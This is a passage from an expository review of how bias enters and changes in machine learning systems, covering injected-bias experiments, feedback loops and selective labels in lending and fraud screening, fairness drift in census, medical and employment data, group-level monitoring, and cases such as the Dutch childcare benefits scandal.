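In all of these studies, the researchers knew what was wrong with the data because they had introduced the bias themselves. *Bias on Demand* (Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) generates entire datasets from equations, so the researchers also knew what the data would be without the bias. The generator can add historical, measurement, representation and omitted variable bias, separately or together.

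A shorter paper by Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues, also called *Bias On Demand*, gives the equations for the first three. In simplified form, with Z = 1 for the disadvantaged group, two of them are:

historical bias: true income = ordinary variation − b × Z

measurement bias: recorded income = true income − m × Z + noise

Suppose b and m are each 5,000 euros and women are the disadvantaged group. Either bias makes women's recorded incomes 5,000 euros lower on average, so a bank that looked only at incomes could not tell which bias its data had. According to Baumann and colleagues, the two biases are statistically very similar but arise through different mechanisms.

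Deleting Z has different effects under historical bias and measurement bias. Suppose people can repay a loan if they really earn at least 30,000. Under historical bias, a recorded income of 30,000 means the same for everyone, so a model does not need Z. Under measurement bias, a woman recorded at 25,000 really earns 30,000. A model with Z can learn this from past repayments and use a lower cut-off for women. A model without Z has to use the same cut-off for everyone. If that cut-off is 27,500, it rejects women who really earn between 30,000 and 32,500 and accepts men who earn between 27,500 and 30,000. Baumann and colleagues found in their experiments that removing Z can create unfairness in this way.

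This helps reconcile them with Legast and colleagues, who found unawareness so effective. In the student data, the researchers distorted the labels or the selection of people but left the features unchanged, so a given set of features meant the same thing for both sexes. That is no longer true when the features have measurement bias.

If the repayment records are reliable, the bank can tell the two biases apart by comparing men and women with the same recorded income. Equal repayment rates point to historical bias, and higher rates among women point to measurement bias. The bank can't make this check when the bias is in the label itself. *ProbLog4Fairness* notes that historical and measurement bias in the label are mathematically equivalent in the generator and uses a single parameter for both.

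Different types of bias still need different remedies. Baumann and colleagues found that post-processing can deal with several types, often without reducing accuracy, but not with measurement bias in the label. Suppose a bank's records show women defaulting more often than men. If the difference is real and results from past disadvantages, thresholds that equalise error rates in the records also equalise the real error rates. But if it appears because clerks record late payments more strictly for women, the real error rates may still differ. The bank would have to find out how its clerks record payments to know which case applies.

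### What "unbiased" means

In the experiments on existing datasets, the test data exclude only the bias that the researchers added. Ceccon and colleagues define "unbiased" in a footnote as a simple random sample of the original dataset. The original data can also have problems. Compas records only the reoffending that the authorities know about, and software extracted the X-ray diagnoses from written reports. Before the researchers added bias, the gap was already 0.36 for unmarried people in Adult and 0.33 in the Crime data.

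The increases in the gap still measure the effect of additional errors, but not how far the model is from the truth. If the original labels already missed 20% of the deserving women, flipping 20% of the remaining positive labels would make the training data miss 36% of them. The "original data" column would then describe a model that was already biased.

Rankings of remedies are more vulnerable to errors in the original labels, because a remedy that corrects those errors looks less accurate when the test labels contain them too. This particularly affects the ranking by Sharma and colleagues, who compared remedies on Adult, Compas and German credit data without first checking the original labels.

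Because of such criticism, Legast and colleagues avoided those three datasets and chose ones with nearly equal outcomes across groups. Equal outcomes do not prove that the labels are right, since labelling errors in one group can hide a real difference. The choice also favours remedies that aim for equal outcomes. In their results, demographic parity and equal error rates always improved together on fair data. The two could not keep improving together for an accurate model if the groups' true outcome rates differed, as they would if fraud were more common among a bank's older applicants.

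Generated data avoid the problem of unknown errors, but someone still has to decide what counts as a bias. Baumann and colleagues describe two opposing assumptions. Under "What You See Is What You Get", the records reflect people's real qualities, and differences between groups are legitimate grounds for different decisions. Under "We're All Equal", the groups have the same qualities, so any recorded difference is a distortion. A lower average income for women counts as historical bias only if one believes that women and men have equal potential and that social barriers explain the difference. Ceccon and colleagues also accept that biased data may be impossible to distinguish from accurate data about groups that really differ.

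## Simulations in which a model alters its own future data

In the experiments so far, researchers put a bias into the data before training a model. A model can also create bias after deployment, because a bank's decisions affect how fraudsters behave and which outcomes the bank sees. Researchers mostly study this in simulations, which include the outcomes a real bank never learns.

### Two ways to change the data

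In performative prediction, an organization such as a bank deploys a model, people react to its decisions or feel their effects, and the next batch of data reflects the result. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a lender that charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default and so confirms the prediction. The opposite can happen when a hospital gives extra care to patients at risk of readmission, because the care keeps them at home and makes the prediction look wrong.

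Selective labels limit the bank's data even if nobody reacts to its decisions. To retrain the model, the bank has to either leave out the applicants it refused or guess their labels.

Dynamic bias can arise when fraudsters change their methods, which can remove a class-conditional bias, or when guessed labels add a label bias that the original training set lacked.

Feedback can even create a difference between groups that start out the same. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes an urn model of predictive policing. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate and one recorded incident each. Every day the police choose a district with probability proportional to its recorded incidents, and record one more incident there. The first district's share of patrols eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere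 between 0% and 100%. One proposed remedy is to give each incident less weight where patrols are frequent.

Whether repeated retraining leads to a stable model depends on how strongly people react to the model. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, restate a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues. Roughly, if each change in the model leads to a smaller change at the next retraining, the model approaches a stable point, where retraining on the data that the model itself brings about leaves it unchanged. For example, a bank might move its cut-off by 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. A stable model can still be far from the best one, and the theorem does not guarantee that it is fair.

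### When fraudsters adapt

In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal and colleagues simulated fraudsters who learn to avoid detection. As in their experiments on class-conditional bias, two added features made fraud easier to detect in one of two invented groups, but these features no longer helped in the test data. Jesus and colleagues later built the same kind of change into Variant V of their suite.

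The researchers trained 50 LightGBM models and selected the ones that did best when fraudsters did not adapt. Once the fraudsters adapted, the selected models caught much less fraud and had a larger gap in false positive rates. They did worse on both measures than models that never had the two extra features, because they had relied so heavily on those features that they missed useful patterns in the rest of the data.

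An invented example shows how a model with more information can end up performing worse. Suppose that on one feature, honest applicants in both groups centre on 0 and fraudulent ones on 2. A second feature matters only in group B, where honest applicants centre on 0 and fraudulent ones on 3. After the fraudsters adapt, they centre on 0 as well. Each distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the bank flags 5% of honest applicants overall.

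| Model | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Fraud caught, A | Fraud caught, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the second feature | 5.0% | 5.0% | 64% | 64% |
| With it, before fraudsters adapt | 7.9% | 2.1% | 72% | 94% |
| With it, after fraudsters adapt | 7.9% | 2.1% | 72% | 18% |

The second feature raises the share of fraud caught from 64% to 83%, but that share falls to 45% after the fraudsters adapt. In group B, the model now treats an ordinary value of the second feature as evidence of honesty, so it misses most of the fraud.

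The false positive rates stay the same here, as in the earlier example of fraudsters who learn to disguise themselves. But Pombal and colleagues report that the gap in these rates grew after the fraudsters adapted, so their simulation probably also changed the honest applicants' values of the two features, unless the increase was due to chance. If only fraudsters change, a bank has to track how much fraud it misses, because its false positive rates will not show the change.

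### When a model's flags become labels

In their other scenario, Pombal and colleagues simulated a bank that records every application it flags as fraud and trains its next model on those records. They describe this as common practice. They divided eight months of data as follows, and they explain in their poster when the false labels enter.

| Step | Training months | Validation month | Test month | False labels in |
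|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 3 | 4 | 5 | Neither training nor validation |
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 5 | 6 | Validation |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | 6 | 7 | Training and validation |
| 3 | 1 to 6 | 7 | 8 | Training and validation |

At each step, the bank sets the threshold so that the model flags 5% of the applicants recorded as honest in the validation month. The false positive rate therefore stays at 5% in the bank's records. The rate for older applicants rises from 8% to 30% when measured against the true labels in the test month.

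The paper gives the change for younger applicants as 15% to 15%, although the same sentence says that the rates tripled. The first figure is probably a misprint for about 5%, which would triple to 15% and fits an overall starting rate near 5%.

A simple calculation shows why the true rate rises. Suppose every new model ranks applicants in the same order as the old one. The first model flags the top 5% of honest applicants, and the bank records them as fraudsters. To flag 5% of the 95% who still count as honest, the next model must flag another 4.75%, so its true false positive rate is 9.75%. After k steps the rate is

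true false positive rate = 1 − 0.95^(k + 1)

At step 3 this gives 18.5%. If about 80% of applicants are younger, as in the records that Jesus and colleagues describe, final rates of 15% for younger applicants and 30% for older ones average 18%. The calculation therefore accounts for most of the increase without assuming any change in who applies.

The researchers then gave each group its own threshold, chosen to equalise the false positive rates in the validation month. The true rates still tended to diverge, even though the rates measured on the validation data were equal. The simple calculation doesn't predict this, because it has both groups reaching 18.5%. This may be because the retrained models copied the earlier flags more closely in one group. The bank would then have to lower that group's threshold further to flag 5% of the people it still considers honest.

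Discarding older training data, which many companies do to save storage and computing time, seemed to bring the true rates closer to what the bank believed, but it widened the gap between the age groups.

If younger applicants did start at about 5%, the gap between the groups grew from 3 to 15 percentage points. But the ratio of the two rates, the paper's own measure of fairness, fell only from about 0.6 to 0.5. Most of the harm was a large rise in wrongful refusals in both groups. A real bank would probably notice this before step 3, because it would be refusing nearly a fifth of all applications, and it can count refusals without labels.

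### When decisions change outcomes

A classifier can satisfy a fairness criterion in training and violate it after deployment even if exactly the same people apply. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, prove this for predictions that lead to an intervention, such as treating a patient or granting a loan. For people with given characteristics, the observed outcome rate is

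(1 − share treated) × rate without treatment + share treated × rate with treatment

Deploying a model changes the share treated. That changes the recorded outcomes and therefore any measure that uses them.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients in each of two groups, A and B, and flags 200 in each group as likely to be readmitted. Without extra care, 100 of the flagged patients and 50 of the others in each group would be readmitted. The hospital offers flagged patients home visits that halve their readmissions, but only those in group A live close enough to get them.

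| Measure | Both groups before | Group A after | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 / 850 = 12% | 150 / 900 = 17% | 12% |
| False negative rate | 50 / 150 = 33% | 50 / 100 = 50% | 33% |
| Precision | 100 / 200 = 50% | 50 / 200 = 25% | 50% |

Demographic parity still holds because it uses only the predictions, which are unchanged, but predictive equality, equal opportunity and equal precision no longer hold. The model also appears to work worse for group A, the group that benefited. These measures can become more misleading the more a prediction improves decisions.

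Mishler and Dalmasso illustrate the theorem with a simulation of loan applicants who want to become homeowners. One of their predictors relies on a feature unrelated to anything else, so it has equal error rates in both groups. If lenders approve every applicant in one group who is predicted to become a homeowner, that group's false positive rate falls from 31% to 14% and its false negative rate from 69% to 65%. The other group's rates stay the same. This example is artificial because the predictor is useless, but the hospital's numbers show the same problem with a useful one.

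As a remedy, they suggest comparing predictions with what would have happened without the intervention. At the hospital, this gives 12% and 33% for both groups before and after deployment. But the hospital cannot observe which flagged patients would have returned without the visits. To estimate this, it would need a randomised trial, or records of everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. For a bank, the intervention is refusing an applicant, so the outcome without it is whether the account would have turned fraudulent. The bank lacks this label for the applicants it refused.

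The result also assumes that applicants' features do not change. If they do, demographic parity can fail too, as the earlier comparison of different kinds of drift showed.

### Leaving out the refused applicants

A bank can avoid guessed labels by using only the applicants it accepted, but this makes some fairness measures meaningless. In lending, every accepted applicant got a loan, so the true positive rate is 100% in every group and the equal-opportunity gap is always zero. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. In fraud screening, the gap in false positive rates is also always zero, because none of the applicants with a known outcome were refused.

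Filling in the missing labels with a second model can create an apparent gap between groups where none exists. Suppose 500 people in each of two groups would repay a loan and the bank accepts 400 from each group, so the true acceptance rate among people who would repay is 80% in both. If the second model predicts that 50 refused applicants in one group would have repaid, the measured rate for that group is 400 / 450, or 89%. If it predicts 200 in the other group, the measured rate is 400 / 600, or 67%. Such errors can also hide a real gap, and a bank that trains its model to close the measured gap may only be exploiting the second model's errors.

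Training only on accepted applicants can also cause errors. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives a deliberately extreme example in which every applicant would repay, but 90% have one value of a feature and 10% have the other. The score is the feature multiplied by a weight, which cannot be negative. With any positive weight, the lender accepts only the 10%. They all repay, so retraining raises the weight to the maximum allowed, although the best weight on data from all applicants is zero. Nobody in this example reacts to the model, so the error comes entirely from the missing outcomes of rejected applicants.

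### Remedies and their costs

Lenders have long tried to infer whether refused applicants would have repaid. Scarone (2026), in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, simulated ten rounds of lending and retraining with several methods for doing this. In one dataset, 22.0% of all applicants would default. Training only on accepted applicants reduced the share of defaulters in the training data to 17.1%. Labelling the refused applicants with the model's own predictions raised it to 26.8%, so the training data overstated defaults instead of understating them.

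The method that used the model's own predictions nevertheless had the highest accuracy in all six combinations of dataset and algorithm. A lender that saw every true outcome had lower accuracy than one that trained only on accepted applicants. Choosing a method by accuracy would therefore have favoured the one that distorted the data. Two other inference methods kept the share of defaulters close to the population's, so inferring labels does not always distort the data. The simulation measured the make-up of the training data but not gaps between social groups.

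*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used rare credit data from a randomised trial that represented all borrowers. It found that inferring labels for refused applicants improved scoring models only modestly, and that correcting how lenders evaluate their models was much more promising.

Another approach is to put limits on the missing labels instead of guessing them. The robust method in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* assumes that people with similar features are similarly likely to repay. It uses accepted applicants to work out the highest and lowest plausible chance of repayment for each refused applicant, then trains for the worst case within that range.

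Valdrighi and colleagues compared several methods on 100,000 simulated loan applicants over 400 rounds of retraining. The robust method came closest to matching a model with access to every outcome. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as well as training on accepted applicants only, because more old data from people the lender accepts provides little information about the people it keeps refusing.

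The robust method depends on how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar people. The main experiments assumed that the lender knows this, but a lender with a fixed threshold cannot learn it from accepted applicants alone and would have to accept a few people at random. The fairness penalty in the simulation was based on demographic parity, which needs no labels, so the experiment does not test whether the method would equalise error rates.

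*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* relies more directly on random acceptance, usually called exploration. Its algorithm gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble refused ones, and encourages decisions that improve the resulting estimate. In partly synthetic tests, the algorithm was about as fair and effective as a system that knew all the labels. The method cannot be used with a strict threshold, because some kinds of applicant would have no chance of acceptance and the lender would learn nothing about them.

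In Scarone's simulation, accepting all the applicants the model would have refused reduced accuracy by only 1.5% on one dataset. Accepting 2% to 5% of them was enough to diagnose the problem. But accuracy understates the financial cost, because a default usually costs a lender more than a good loan earns.

The example bank could explore fairly cheaply by accepting a random 5% of the people it flags in each group. It flags 826 people in group A and 347 in group B, so it would open 58 extra accounts, including nine or ten for fraudsters. If the sample was typical, the bank could estimate that its false positive rate was between about 6% and 8% in group A and between 2% and 3.5% in group B, which would confirm the gap between the groups. The estimates are this precise because the bank already knows how many people it flagged and only needs to learn what share of them are honest. However, 58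 labels would be far too few to train a better model, and the bank would have to limit the credit on those accounts to keep its losses small.

### Models trained on other models' output

Language and image models can also alter their own future data, because developers collect training data from an internet that contains more and more generated text and images. *Data Feedback Loops* (2023) links the growth of bias to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. If 60% of the nurses in a dataset are women, a model that portrays nurses as women 60% of the time preserves that proportion. But a model that always chooses the more common sex portrays every nurse as a woman, and the next model learns from those outputs.

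In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) simulated sequences of classifiers, each trained on labels from the one before, and sequences of image generators, each trained on its predecessor's images. When they combined the two on photographs of faces, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared from the data. Such losses can occur even if the original dataset is balanced. The researchers reduced the disparities by selecting training examples so that every combination of group and label stayed represented. This method requires reliable group labels for generated images, and in the simulation those came from another classifier.

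Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model on short professional biographies and then, for five rounds, on biographies it had generated itself. The model either completed the openings of real biographies or wrote new ones after seeing three examples. In one version, each round continued training the previous model, and in the other, each round restarted from an earlier model. They then tested how well the model identified the professions of men and women in real biographies. The table gives the equal-opportunity gap, which combines the differences between men and women across 28 professions.

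| Round | Completions, continued | New texts, continued | Completions, restarted | New texts, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |
| General knowledge score after round 5 (42.1 at the start) | 32.1 | 24.6 | 39.1 | 37.3 |

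According to Proskurina and colleagues, fairness declines before the usual signs of a failing model appear. The first round supports this, since the gap widened in all four columns while the knowledge score hardly changed in most of them. The evidence from later rounds is less clear. With completions and continued training, the gap grew most in round 4, after the knowledge score had dropped to 35.5. With new texts and continued training, the gap returned almost to its starting value, but by then the model did no better than guessing on the knowledge test.

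The researchers also point out that the model got better at predicting text, as its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 16.1 to 10.6 in the first column. But they measured this on each round's training data, which the model had largely written, so the improvement may only mean that its writing had become more predictable. All the results come from one small model and one dataset, so they do not show how a large model trained on a mixture of human and generated text would behave.

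### What the simulations leave out

Every simulation needs a rule for how people react, and the results depend on that rule. Gohar and colleagues describe a well-known lending model in which a loan raises the credit scores of borrowers who repay and lowers those of borrowers who default. In this model, demographic parity and equal opportunity can each make a group's average score rise, stay the same or fall, depending on how many people the lender accepts. Many studies in their survey propose a model of how people react, show that ordinary policies are unfair under it and then offer a policy that works under the same model. Some of these policies need far more trial and error than would be practical for a real lender.

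Feedback is helpful under other assumptions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* cites work by Somerstep, Ritov and Sun in which a decision maker steers the population until both groups respond in the same way. The two groups' error rates can then match.

The fraud simulations also start from records that an earlier system had filtered, so the records contain few of the applicants that system refused. The simulations include no investigators who might correct a false flag, and the fraudsters in the adaptation experiment change their methods only once.

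The simulations also do not let people change groups. That is reasonable for race or sex in a study of lending, but a fraudster can choose which age to put on a form. If a bank becomes stricter with applicants who say they are over 50, fraudsters can say they are 30. Fraud would then become more common among applications that list a younger age, while honest older applicants would still be treated more strictly until the bank retrained its model.

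## Evidence from data over time and from systems in use

Records that span several years and systems that governments and companies have used on real people contain real changes, unlike simulations. But nobody deliberately added the bias, so researchers have to work out what caused a gap between groups.

### Census data across years and states

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, built five prediction tasks from a large annual US census survey, including one to predict whether a working adult earns more than $50,000. They trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on data from each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell over time for most tasks, but gaps between groups in true positive rates and selection rates stayed almost constant. Models they had corrected for demographic parity or equal opportunity using the 2014 data also kept their smaller gaps.

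Ding and colleagues do not explain this stability. Perhaps the main change was in prevalence, as the share of people earning over $50,000 rose over the years. Asiaee and Aryan proved that when only prevalence changes, a fixed model's error rates stay the same but its accuracy can fall. Suppose a model recognises 65% of high earners and 90% of everyone else. If the share of high earners rises from 33% to 37%, accuracy drops by one percentage point although neither rate has changed. The gap in selection rates also stays nearly constant if prevalence rises by similar amounts in both groups.

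The effects of moving a model between states were much less predictable. Accuracy and fairness could each get better or worse, and a model that satisfied demographic parity in one state could violate it in another. Setting a different threshold for each group to achieve demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by nearly five in others. When the researchers set these thresholds separately for each state instead of once for the whole country, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 80.2%, and selection rates were almost equal under both approaches. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that features differ more between states than over time within a state.

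The period from 2014 to 2018 was short and economically calm, so a recession might have changed the gaps more. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found the largest changes in racial gaps in the test years 2020 and 2021, but that study used a simulated recession.

Ding and colleagues also compared data from 1994 and 2018. The newer dataset was 32 times as large, but the gap in true positive rates between white and Black people was wider, at 14.8 percentage points compared with 11.5. They conclude that more data and social progress do not automatically reduce disparities. However, the comparison uses the same $50,000 income threshold for both years. About 24% of people earned more than that in 1994, compared with 37% of those in the 2018 dataset, so the models were predicting different things.

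The $50,000 income threshold also matters for the many experiments that use Adult, a dataset drawn from the same 1994 survey. Only about 11% of women and 12% of Black people earned that much. A standard model is more accurate for women (92.7%) than overall (85%), largely because predicting "low income" is usually right for women. Changing the threshold substantially changed the size of the gaps and the effects of the remedies.

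### German job seekers

Fairness can also change while overall performance holds steady. Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, used German employment records from 2010 to 2016 to predict who would stay unemployed for more than a year. They trained a new random forest on each year's data and tested it on the next year's. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, hardly changed, but the difference in false negative rates between German and non-German job seekers grew considerably. The models also exaggerated the difference in long-term unemployment rates between the two groups. If an employment office used such a model to offer early support, the false negatives would be people who needed help and did not get it.

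Retraining may explain why these results differ from the census results. Ding and colleagues kept each model fixed, while Schenk and Kern trained a new one every year. In the earlier bell-curve example, when fraud doubled, the error rates changed only if the bank retrained its model. The two studies also differ in country, outcome and groups, so comparing them can't show whether retraining caused the difference. Testing the first German model on all the later years would have shown how much of the change came from retraining.

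### Models that move between clinics

A model that is about equally accurate across age groups in one country can have large accuracy gaps between them in another. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to recognise skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from a US teledermatology service. A case counted as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three suggestions. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on US test cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

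To find out what had changed, the researchers assumed a causal order in which age and sex affect the disease, and all three affect the photograph. They then tested each step while holding the earlier ones equal. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. After the researchers weighted the data to match age and sex, 3 of the 27 diagnostic categories still differed in frequency. When they also matched the diagnosis, the photographs still differed.

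So the groups, labels and features all changed at once. Most experiments with injected bias change one thing at a time, and the theorems about drift usually hold something fixed, so neither shows what to expect in Colombia. The tests detect that a step changed, but they don't measure how much of the 12.86 points that change caused.

In a second study, Schrouff and colleagues predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. They trained the model on general units at a Boston hospital and tested it on the same hospital's cardiac units. The accuracy gap between the sexes rose from 1 to 2.7 percentage points. The largest gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups with less accurate predictions in the general units and among those with more accurate predictions in the cardiac units. A hospital that tracked only the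 size of the largest age gap would have missed this change. The definition of dynamic bias in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* does not cover it either.

### Ten years of surgery

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed models for much longer. Using records of 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals, they trained random forests on the operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then tested the models every three months from 2014 to 2023. No hospital used these models, but their design follows a risk calculator that surgeons use.

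From the start, the models' true positive rate for readmission was 14 percentage points lower for women than for men, and their false positive rate was 11 points lower. For pneumonia, the rates were 18 and 9 points lower. Both outcomes were less common among women, and prevalence disparity produces this pattern. The results help confirm that effect in real patients, although the features may also have differed between the sexes.

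Over the ten years, the gap in accuracy between women and men widened for all three outcomes. For pneumonia, accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for white ones. Prevalence alone cannot explain these changes, because the fixed models' false positive rates rose, so the features of patients without complications must have changed. The records suggest this too, with heart failure rising from 9.9% of patients in 2013 to 12.3% in later years, and kidney failure from 11.5% to 14.6%. Sicker patients get higher risk scores, which leads to more false alarms. But doctors may also have recorded existing illnesses more thoroughly, which would have the same effect on the scores.

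Davis and colleagues also tested a second version of each model, in which a program tracked how well the predicted risks matched actual outcomes across all patients and adjusted the predictions when the match got worse. The program did not measure the match separately for each group.

| Outcome | Adjustments in ten years | Accuracy gap between women and men after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | Still widened, but less |
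| Readmission | 6 | Returned to near its original size |
| Pneumonia | 4 | Widened about as much as without adjustment |

Another measure for pneumonia gave the opposite impression. The unadjusted model's predicted risks became less accurate for men and stayed about as accurate for women, so the gap between them narrowed and the model looked fairer. The adjustments helped men more than women, which left a larger gap than if the model had not been adjusted. Men accounted for 91% of the operations, so an adjustment based on all patients mostly reflects errors for men.

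Retraining only on recent data can widen gaps between groups. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) predicted weeks of dangerously high blood sugar in 496 young people with diabetes. They divided each of four datasets into six periods and compared several ways of updating the model. Training only on the latest period widened the gaps in selection rates and true positive rates. Training on a random sample of about the same size from all earlier periods did not, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. In the fraud simulation by Pombal and colleagues, discarding old data also widened the gap between age groups.

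However, the datasets had between 99 and 181 participants each, so each period covered only 17 to 30 people on average. Splitting so few people by sex or family income leaves tiny groups, and the most recent period can easily be unusual by chance. This would be less of a problem for a large bank with thousands of recent applicants.

### How monitoring by group works

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* uses the term "fairness drift" for performance that changes differently across groups, and raises the question of when such drift should lead a hospital to pause a tool. According to Schenk and Kern, organisations usually use overall performance to decide when to retrain a model. In their German data, this approach would have missed the growing gap between groups.

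Monitoring by group means calculating error rates for each group in successive batches of cases and watching the difference. Because the difference varies by chance, the organisation needs a rule for when to react. One common rule, CUSUM, keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + current gap − normal gap − allowance)

The allowance stops small fluctuations from adding up, and an alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested this on synthetic patients in batches of 1,200, with an allowance of 0.005 and a threshold that averaged 0.31 at the middle setting. If the gap jumps from a normal level of 0.20 to 0.30, each batch adds 0.095 to the total, so the alarm sounds at the fourth batch, after 4,800 patients. If the gap rises only to 0.22, each batch adds 0.015, and the alarm takes 21 batches, or about 25,000 patients.

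A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false ones. The table shows the results of 48 simulations. In each one, the researchers made the model worse for poorly insured patients halfway through.

| Threshold | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41 of 48 | 1.5 batches | 59 |
| Middle | 40 of 48 | 2.5 batches | 27 |
| High | 38 of 48 | 2.9 batches | 11 |

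The right threshold also depends on the population. Roy and colleagues simulated three populations for each disease, using three random seeds. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one seed, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. A hospital that copied a threshold from elsewhere could get constant alarms or none. The data were simulated with a large, deliberate fault, so the results illustrate the trade-off but do not give error rates for real hospitals.

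Some measures are easier to monitor than others. With the example bank's 200 frauds in group A, chance alone can move the measured false negative rate by about 6 percentage points in either direction. The false positive rate is measured on 9,800 honest applicants, so chance moves it by only about half a point, provided that the bank can find out who was honest. Waiting for outcomes also delays monitoring. A hospital knows within 30 days whether a patient has returned, but an employment office has to wait a year to learn who became long-term unemployed.

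### A health programme that predicted costs

Monitoring compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so it cannot detect flaws in those outcomes. The best-known example is the US health algorithm that chose patients for extra care by their predicted costs. As Roy and colleagues recount, Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, although the algorithm's overall performance did not reveal a problem.

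Suppose, for example, that a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic illness on white patients and $1,500 on Black patients, who have less access to care. A programme that admits everyone with predicted costs of at least $8,000 would accept white patients with four illnesses but Black patients only if they have six. The predictions can be perfectly accurate for both groups because the costs do differ.

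Pombal and colleagues would classify this as label bias, and Suresh and Guttag as measurement bias. Collecting more records of Black patients would not help, because the new records would contain the same low costs. The remedy is to predict something closer to illness. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

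The researchers could diagnose the fault because medical records gave them a second measure of health. Someone with only the algorithm's features, scores and costs would have found that it predicted costs accurately. The diagnosis also depends on the programme's purpose, because cost would have been the right label for an insurer that wanted to set a budget.

### Welfare fraud in the Netherlands

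The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved several kinds of bias. The tax authority wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of fraud and demanded large repayments, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The country's data protection authority found that the risk model used applicants' Dutch citizenship as an indicator, so group membership was a direct input. The reliance on public tips that Favier and colleagues describe was another problem.

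Tips can distort the records even if investigators never make a mistake. Suppose 2% of claimants commit fraud in each of two groups of 10,000, and the tips are no better than random guesses. Neighbours report 2,000 people in one group and 500 in the other. Investigators find 40 frauds in the first group and 10 in the second. If the authority counts everyone else as honest, fraud appears four times as common in the first group. If it trains its model only on the people it investigated, the rate is 2% in both. How much damage the biased tips do therefore depends on how the authority treats people it never checked.

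This would not have been enough in the real case. Officials treated innocent families as fraudsters, so their records could also contain label bias. Removing citizenship from the model would not have corrected the labels or the tips.

Enforcement records remain a doubtful source of labels. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis at the Dutch benefits agency UWV, which found that the fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more heavily. The report does not mention a model, but any model trained on these fines would learn the difference. More frequent fines could reflect more offences, more checks or stricter decisions. Heavier fines are stronger evidence of stricter decisions, if the offences were similar.

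Even an algorithm meant to help people can influence fraud records. According to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), the office that pays these benefits uses an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay large sums and offers them a personal adviser. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of them found by the algorithm. But the national audit office warned in 2025 that staff who look for misuse could read the advisers' notes. If they acted on those notes, the algorithm would partly determine whom they investigated, which would introduce a new selection bias into later fraud records.

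In 2025, Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* jointly reported on Amsterdam's attempt to build a fairer system from the start. The city trained a model on past investigations to pick out welfare applications for closer investigation. An early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The city reweighted the training data, which largely removed this gap in tests. In a live pilot, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it.

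Reweighting may have worked on past cases and failed on the pilot's new applicants because the past cases were people whom officials had already found suspicious. That would be dynamic bias, and the city would need labels from a random sample of current applications to correct it. The weights may also have overcorrected, if irregularities were more common in one group. The reversal may also have been partly chance, since a pilot produces few confirmed cases in each group. These explanations call for different remedies, and the direction of the gap alone is not enough to tell which of them apply.

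### Measuring label bias with invented applicants

In hiring, researchers can measure label bias directly by sending employers invented applications. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment of this kind that sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The résumés showed comparable skills and experience but different ages. Employers called back 18.7% of applicants aged about 30 and 14.0% of those aged about 50 or 65.

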